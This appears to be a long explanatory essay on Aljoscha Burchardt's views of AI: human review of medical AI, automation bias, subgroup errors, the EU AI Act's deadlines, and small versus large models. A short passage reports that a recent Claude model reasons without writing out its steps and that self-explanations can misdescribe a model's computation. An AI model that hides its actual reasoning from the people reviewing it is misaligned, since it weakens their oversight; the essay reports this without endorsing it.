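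The trial was small. Slow recruitment, dropouts and lack of money kept it short of the planned 122 patients and two years of observation. The researchers had also expected only 10–15% of patients in usual care to have the conversation, but more did, which left less room for improvement. The trial can't rule out a modest benefit from a program that doctors actually use. The doctors had full control over the decision, and most rarely looked at the machine's advice.

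### Errors hidden in an average

Even an attentive doctor can't tell from one patient's score whether the program is less reliable for similar patients. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) compared how well three medical models performed across groups of patients. One model, which predicted deaths in an American intensive care unit, scored 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients on the scale used in the kidney studies, which looks like a small difference.

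The gap was much larger on a measure of how well the model identifies patients who will die while limiting false alarms. The model scored 0.62 for White patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. Part of this gap may arise because the measure tends to fall when deaths are rarer, and 9% of the Black patients died, compared with 13% of patients overall. The model still did significantly better for White than for Black patients in a statistical test. There was no significant difference between men and women.

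Another model sorted emergency patients by urgency. It recognised 86% of the most urgent cases, but only 67% when the record gave no age. Like the insurer's algorithm, it had learned from human decisions that were sometimes flawed. A manual check found that about 30% of the urgency labels in the real-world data were wrong.

The researchers recommend giving each model a "package insert", like the leaflet in a box of medicine, that reports the model's results for different groups and describes its training data. Doctors could then see when to be more careful. The researchers also warn that this kind of transparency must not become a substitute for fairness. Telling a doctor that a model works badly for Black women does not improve its predictions for them.

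### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewer tends to agree with whatever the machine suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% even among very experienced ones. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would, so these figures don't show how often radiologists are misled in practice.

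Training and explanations are the usual remedies, but neither is reliable. Sánchez cites a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given some wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given its normal suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that explanations do not consistently reduce deference and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

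But people can also work well with AI. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, also covered by Sánchez, AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. It also cut the reading work by 44%. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. The cardiologists caught most of these fabrications and made fewer errors overall with the model's help.

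Sánchez suggests that the difference may depend on how easily a person can check the result. A radiologist can look again at a spot the machine has marked, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose can take as much thought as making one. This is still a hypothesis, but it would help explain why access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' scores on written cases (76% with it, 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites later work with better results, especially when doctors had training or the model was part of a shared workflow.

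If Sánchez is right, Burchardt chose a favourable example, because the dermatologist in it can examine the birthmark herself. A doctor who reads a prediction that a kidney may fail within 90 days can't check it directly.

### Explanations that don't match the calculation

An explanation can also be wrong about how the result arose. Many common methods estimate afterwards which inputs affected the result. Sánchez points out that these estimates can change when the input changes slightly, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A language model's explanation of its own answer can be wrong too, because it is also generated text and may not describe the calculation behind that answer.

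Researchers have tried to solve this by studying the network itself, with limited success so far. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now prioritises work that is likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting unwanted behaviour that a model does not put into words. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

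Written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable guide to how a model reached its answer. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A person who reads only the written steps may therefore miss more of how the model got there.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete account of why a large model gave a certain answer. It is less serious in Burchardt's insurance case. The company found out that its algorithm relied on addresses, and it could have confirmed this by changing them, neither of which required understanding every part of the program.

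### When the reviewer forgets how to do the task

In an interview for Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *3 Jahre ChatGPT* (2025), Burchardt warned that if people get used to ChatGPT picking out the contentious points in any document, "in the end nobody can do it themselves any more" (translated). He asked which skills people should still have. He also pointed out that many employees will soon retire and take with them their knowledge of customers, processes and how laws are interpreted.

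There is little direct evidence yet. Sánchez found one study, of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared only the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after and had no control group, so a change in patients could explain some of the drop.

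Some of the doctors Samhammer and colleagues interviewed worried that younger doctors would rely on AI before developing their own clinical instinct. In the kidney experiment, the junior doctors were the ones who seemed to benefit from the program, so they may also be the most tempted to rely on it.

Burchardt was talking about office work, but his warning also applies to the human in the loop. A reviewer who can no longer do the task has little basis for overruling the machine. To stay in practice, reviewers would have to decide some cases before seeing the machine's answer. In the constructed insurance example, staff might do this for one application in twenty, including applications from district B. That would take some of the time the algorithm saves, but the staff would keep their skills and probably find a few of the people the rule wrongly turns away.

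## Regulation and a European way of building AI

An insurer has little reason to pay for such checks unless its customers demand them or the law requires them, so human control of automated decisions is also a matter for legislators. Burchardt advised the German parliament on AI from 2018 to 2020. He has since criticised the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024.

### The study commission

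A study commission (Enquete-Kommission) is a body of Bundestag members and outside experts that advises parliament on a long-term question. The one on AI had 19 of each. The liberal FDP nominated Burchardt, but he said in the 2018 panel discussion printed in FIfF-Kommunikation that he belonged to no party and was there as a scientist. The commission had held its first session the day before, and he described its task as learning about the subject together, agreeing on what they were talking about, easing some fears, and finding the opportunities and the "no-go areas".

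The commission divided its work among six project groups. The Bundestag's official list of June 2020, *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), places Burchardt in the groups on the economy and on the media. In both he held the FDP's only full seat, with an FDP member of parliament as his deputy.

At the first session the members argued about whether to meet in public. The Greens wanted every session open. Burchardt said he often agreed with the Greens, but not on this. He argued that politicians sometimes had to show where they really stood, and he wanted to be able to say something as a scientist "without my boss hearing it on television" (translated). He suggested opening only some of the sessions. He also pointed out that nobody sits in when Coca-Cola plans its marketing, and the moderator, Constanze Kurz, objected to comparing parliament with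 a company.

His argument is reasonable for early discussions, in which people should be free to change their minds. But each parliamentary group had chosen its own experts, so the public had good reason to want to know what they said. Closed meetings also wouldn't have kept much from his boss, Antonio Krüger, who became head of DFKI in 2019 and sat on the same commission for the CDU/CSU.

The commission delivered its final report in October 2020. The recommendations are those of the commission as a whole rather than Burchardt's own, and members who disagreed could add dissenting opinions. He did not belong to the group on work, education and research, which had published a provisional summary through the Bundestag that September. The group's majority wanted people to keep making the decisions about hiring and staff. The majority also suggested that companies could sort AI systems used at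 work by how much harm they might do, as the government's Data Ethics Commission had proposed.

### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

The AI Act also bases its duties on the level of risk. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the original 2021 proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risk. Parliament and the member states then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include large language models.

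The duties under the Act depend largely on what a system is used for. The algorithm in Burchardt's story would count as high-risk if the insurer used it for life or health insurance. Its developer would then have to manage its risks, check the training data, document how it works and design it so that a person can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. The Act also requires that the people overseeing it can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. None of these duties would apply if the insurer used the algorithm for household insurance, even if it had the same flaw.

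Developers of general-purpose models must document their models, give information to companies that build products on them, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

Only some of these duties apply so far:

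| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, for example on social scoring; duty to promote staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot and to mark AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
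| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices |

The newest bans and the last two dates come from the "AI Omnibus", an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Without the amendment, stand-alone high-risk systems would have had to comply from August 2026. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives a committee time to write the technical standards that companies can use to show they comply.

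The postponed duties include human oversight, the part of the Act closest to Burchardt's "human in the loop". Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the content of this duty has not changed. The postponement would give the insurer another year before the duty applied. A program like the one for kidney patients at the Charité would probably have until August 2028 if a company sold it as a medical device.

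### The customer chatbot

In September 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, Burchardt warned that it could stifle innovation. "If things go really badly", he said in Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), even a simple customer chatbot would involve "a boatload of documentation and information requirements". Other experts in the article also wanted fewer requirements and fair opportunities for smaller companies.

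The rules for simple chatbots turned out to be fairly light. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that since August 2026 a company that uses a chatbot has had to tell its customers so, which takes one sentence on a screen. The heavier duties would apply if the chatbot also judged whether a customer deserved a loan.

But a small company first has to work out which of these cases applies to it. The interview study *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) found that small and medium-sized firms often struggle to tell which rules apply to a particular use, especially where the Act overlaps with laws on medical devices, machinery or finance. The Omnibus eases some duties for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. But the law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls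 the changes "more cosmetic than real" and still thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive. So Burchardt was wrong to fear for the simple chatbot, but his general worry about paperwork was fair.

### Is the Act "monolithic"?

He later criticized the AI Act's approach to the technology. In his late-2025 interview with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, he said a more differentiated view of AI architectures would help people get away from a "monolithic perspective" (translated), which he also found in the Act. He seems to have meant the assumption that AI is always one large model, but he did not say which parts of the Act he had in mind.

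This is wrong as a description of the whole Act, which defines AI to include systems that reason from knowledge written by people as well as neural networks. The high-risk duties apply to a small program that ranks job applicants but not to a chatbot that writes birthday poems, however large its model. Rolf Schwartmann, a law professor in Cologne, told the foundation that the Act has weaknesses but that grading rules by risk is the right approach.

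The criticism fits the chapter on general-purpose models better, since the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is aimed at a few very large models. Kai Zenner, who works for MEP Axel Voss and was involved in the negotiations, explained the reason for rules on such models in the same publication. Companies that build on a large model often can't meet their own legal duties without information from its developer, so the developer should have to provide it. If this works, it helps the small, specialised providers that Burchardt would like to see more of.

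A narrower version of his complaint is more convincing. A bank that scores loan applicants with a short formula learned from past loans has largely the same duties under the Act as one that uses a huge neural network, although an applicant could check the formula's result with a calculator. The first bank will find its system easier to explain and supervise, but the Act gives it little other reward for choosing a transparent one.

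### "Trustworthy AI"

European politicians and researchers often say that Europe should compete through "trustworthy AI". Zenner, for example, wants European systems to be known for quality, transparency and respect for privacy and copyright, even if they are not always the fastest. DFKI's magazine presents excellent and trustworthy AI as a European trademark.

Burchardt questioned the term in a June 2026 episode of the podcast "digdeep", according to the programme note, MCML's *Does Europe Have Anything Else to Say About AI, Aljoscha Burchardt?* (2026). The note adds that he raised the more basic question of what role AI should play in society. A plausible reading is that trustworthiness is a property of a product, and a good product can still be wrong for a given role. For example, a program that marks school essays might be accurate, well documented and lawful, but parents might still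 want a teacher to do it.

He used to be closer to the official position. On the 2018 panel he hoped Europe could create "a new quality" (translated) of AI with its own ethical and data protection standards, roughly what others now call trustworthy AI.

### From knowledge-based AI to small models

In 2018 Burchardt also said that Germany would not become another Facebook or Google, but that it had strong engineering and many good medium-sized companies. As a technical alternative, he wanted research that needed less data and was more transparent and more "knowledge-based" (translated), though he admitted that this might sound naive. He cited a question often asked by "Wolfgang", presumably Wolfgang Wahlster, who then headed DFKI: why should a machine learn the laws of nature from data when we already have them?

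Braking distance is a simple example. If a car slows down at a constant rate *a* from speed *v*, physics gives the distance it needs to stop:

distance = *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 55 metres from 100 km/h. A program that contains the formula for braking distance needs only a few test stops to estimate the deceleration *a*, and an engineer can check every step. A neural network without the formula needs many recorded stops, and it may be badly wrong at 100 km/h if none of them was from above 50 km/h.

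Nobody has a formula like this for the meaning of a sentence. The disappointment with FrameNet and the success of neural translation, both in Burchardt's own field, are evidence of that. Knowledge-based AI is most promising where people have already written the knowledge down exactly, as in mechanical engineering. Table.Media's *AI* (2026) reports that European experts and funders, including the German innovation agency Sprind, are still pursuing approaches beyond large language models.

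By 2025 his proposal had become more modest. He told the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung that Europe possibly needs small, targeted models that use less data and electricity, in addition to large ones, and that an ordinary search might be enough for some tasks. He did not want Europe to give up on large models of its own. His example of efficiency was the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had made smaller models out of its large one through distillation, a technique in which a small model learns to imitate a large model's answers. Distillation saves electricity but still requires a large model.

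### Why large models are hard to avoid

General models have often outperformed specialised ones, even at the specialised models' own task, as in translation. Claude, with which Levent Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is also a general-purpose model. A company that spends two years building its own small model may find that a general one has already overtaken it.

Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the Swiss language model Apertus, accepts part of this objection. He told the foundation that a larger model is basically better, but also more expensive to run. Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which is already too many for a laptop. Schlag said the largest models were ten times bigger. But developers test those models on questions such as doctoral-level biology, and he doubted that most companies need that. They want something good enough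 and as cheap as possible, which a smaller model can provide if they are willing to specialise.

Suppose a company sorts ten million invoices a year with a large model that costs one cent per invoice, or €100,000 in total. An equally accurate small model at a tenth of the cost would save €90,000 a year, which might well pay for building it. A company with ten thousand invoices would save only €90, and a task that changes every month would bring no saving. Small models also make sense where data must not leave the building or a machine has no reliable connection. At Fraunhofer IIS's *LLMs in Transition* (2026), Jan Plogsties names running models on smartphones, in vehicles and in industrial systems as a key research question.

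Some European projects have settled for something in between. The German Soofi S, presented in June 2026, has nearly 32 billion parameters. Xpert.Digital's *Sovereign Intelligence from Munich* describes it more as a model for European businesses that care about data protection than as a rival to ChatGPT. Burchardt's advice is good for tasks like these but does not help with the hardest ones, for which Europe would have to build its own large models or buy access to someone else's.

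### Data centres and homework

Large models need a lot of computing power. *We are at the very forefront of research* (Lüber, 2025) reports that the EU announced plans to invest around €200 billion in AI after the Paris AI summit in early 2025. Burchardt is unenthusiastic about spending such money mainly on buildings and chips. He told the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung that building large data centres is for now only a stimulus programme "for Nvidia and concrete" (translated), though not wrong in itself. Nvidia has a delegate on his employer's supervisory board. To lead in technology, he said, Europe also needs data, talent, customers and companies that work together, and it should not copy the Americans a few years later and do it worse.

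Schlag, by contrast, thinks that European researchers already have most of the knowledge, and that the main advantage of the closed American models is often computing power. He therefore thinks Europe needs data centres above all. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026), Thomas Jarzombek, state secretary in the federal digital ministry, also wants companies to invest more in data centres. He warns that Europe concentrates too much on regulation and is falling behind the United States and China.

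The newsletter Internet-Observatorium describes a much larger plan, in which the EU and countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea would put €500 billion into a joint project over four years. That is €125 billion a year, more than a thousand times DFKI's total output in 2025. The newsletter also gives the opposing view that Europe has already missed its chance to build the most advanced models.

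Schlag is probably right that computing power matters most for building such models. But Burchardt was mainly thinking of ordinary companies and public offices, and his argument is stronger there, because another data centre won't help a company that still keeps its customer records on paper. He complained that people watch the global contest, see Germany in "19th or 67th place or so" (translated), and confuse this with the work they need to do on their own digitalisation. Surveys cited by the foundation put the share of German companies using generative AI at between 23% and 48%, often only as an experiment.

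Burchardt's most consistent political argument is that Germany cannot use AI to skip digitalisation. In 2018 he compared German AI policy to the East German slogan "overtake without catching up", because politicians hoped AI would make up for 30 years of neglected digitalisation. In 2026, according to MCML, he said that AI mainly exposes existing weaknesses in administration, business and healthcare.

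He also suggested that companies use AI to pass on the knowledge of employees who are about to retire. Otherwise, he argued, every company will end up with the same general knowledge and nothing to set it apart. He named his employer, DFKI, as one place to go for small, tailored projects, so DFKI would benefit from this advice.

### Digital language equality

Burchardt has worked longer on language than on any other European difference. He co-wrote a 2012 white paper on German in the digital age, part of a series on 30 European languages by the research network META-NET. The aim of such work, now called digital language equality, is for speakers of every European language to have language technology of comparable quality.

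More than 200 experts contributed to the series. For each language, they rated the tools and data on criteria such as quality, coverage and availability. They then compared the languages in four areas: machine translation, speech processing, text analysis, and collections of text and speech. Both steps relied on expert judgement rather than tests of how well the tools worked. No language had excellent support in any area, and only English had good support. German had moderate support in three areas but only fragmentary support in machine translation. Support was weak or non-existent in at least one area for 21 of the 30 languages, and in all four areas for Icelandic, Latvian, Lithuanian and Maltese.

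A later project, European Language Equality, drew up a plan for reaching that aim by 2030. Burchardt's DFKI colleague Georg Rehm helped lead it, and other researchers wrote its report on German.

Large language models have since made many tools available in languages that had almost none in 2012, but the gap has not closed. In a question to the German government, members of the Bundestag objected that nearly all large models come from the United States and represent less widespread languages in less detail than English, and said this raised concerns about Germany's digital independence. The European Commission launched OpenEuroLLM in February 2025 to build models that cover all official EU languages and comply with the AI Act.

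Small languages are a difficult case for Burchardt's preference for small models. A model trained only on Maltese would have little text to learn from, whereas a large multilingual model can use some of what it has learned from other languages. Maltese speakers are therefore probably better off with a large shared model, perhaps with a small one distilled from it for everyday use. They would also gain more than German speakers from methods that need less data, which Burchardt called for in 2018.
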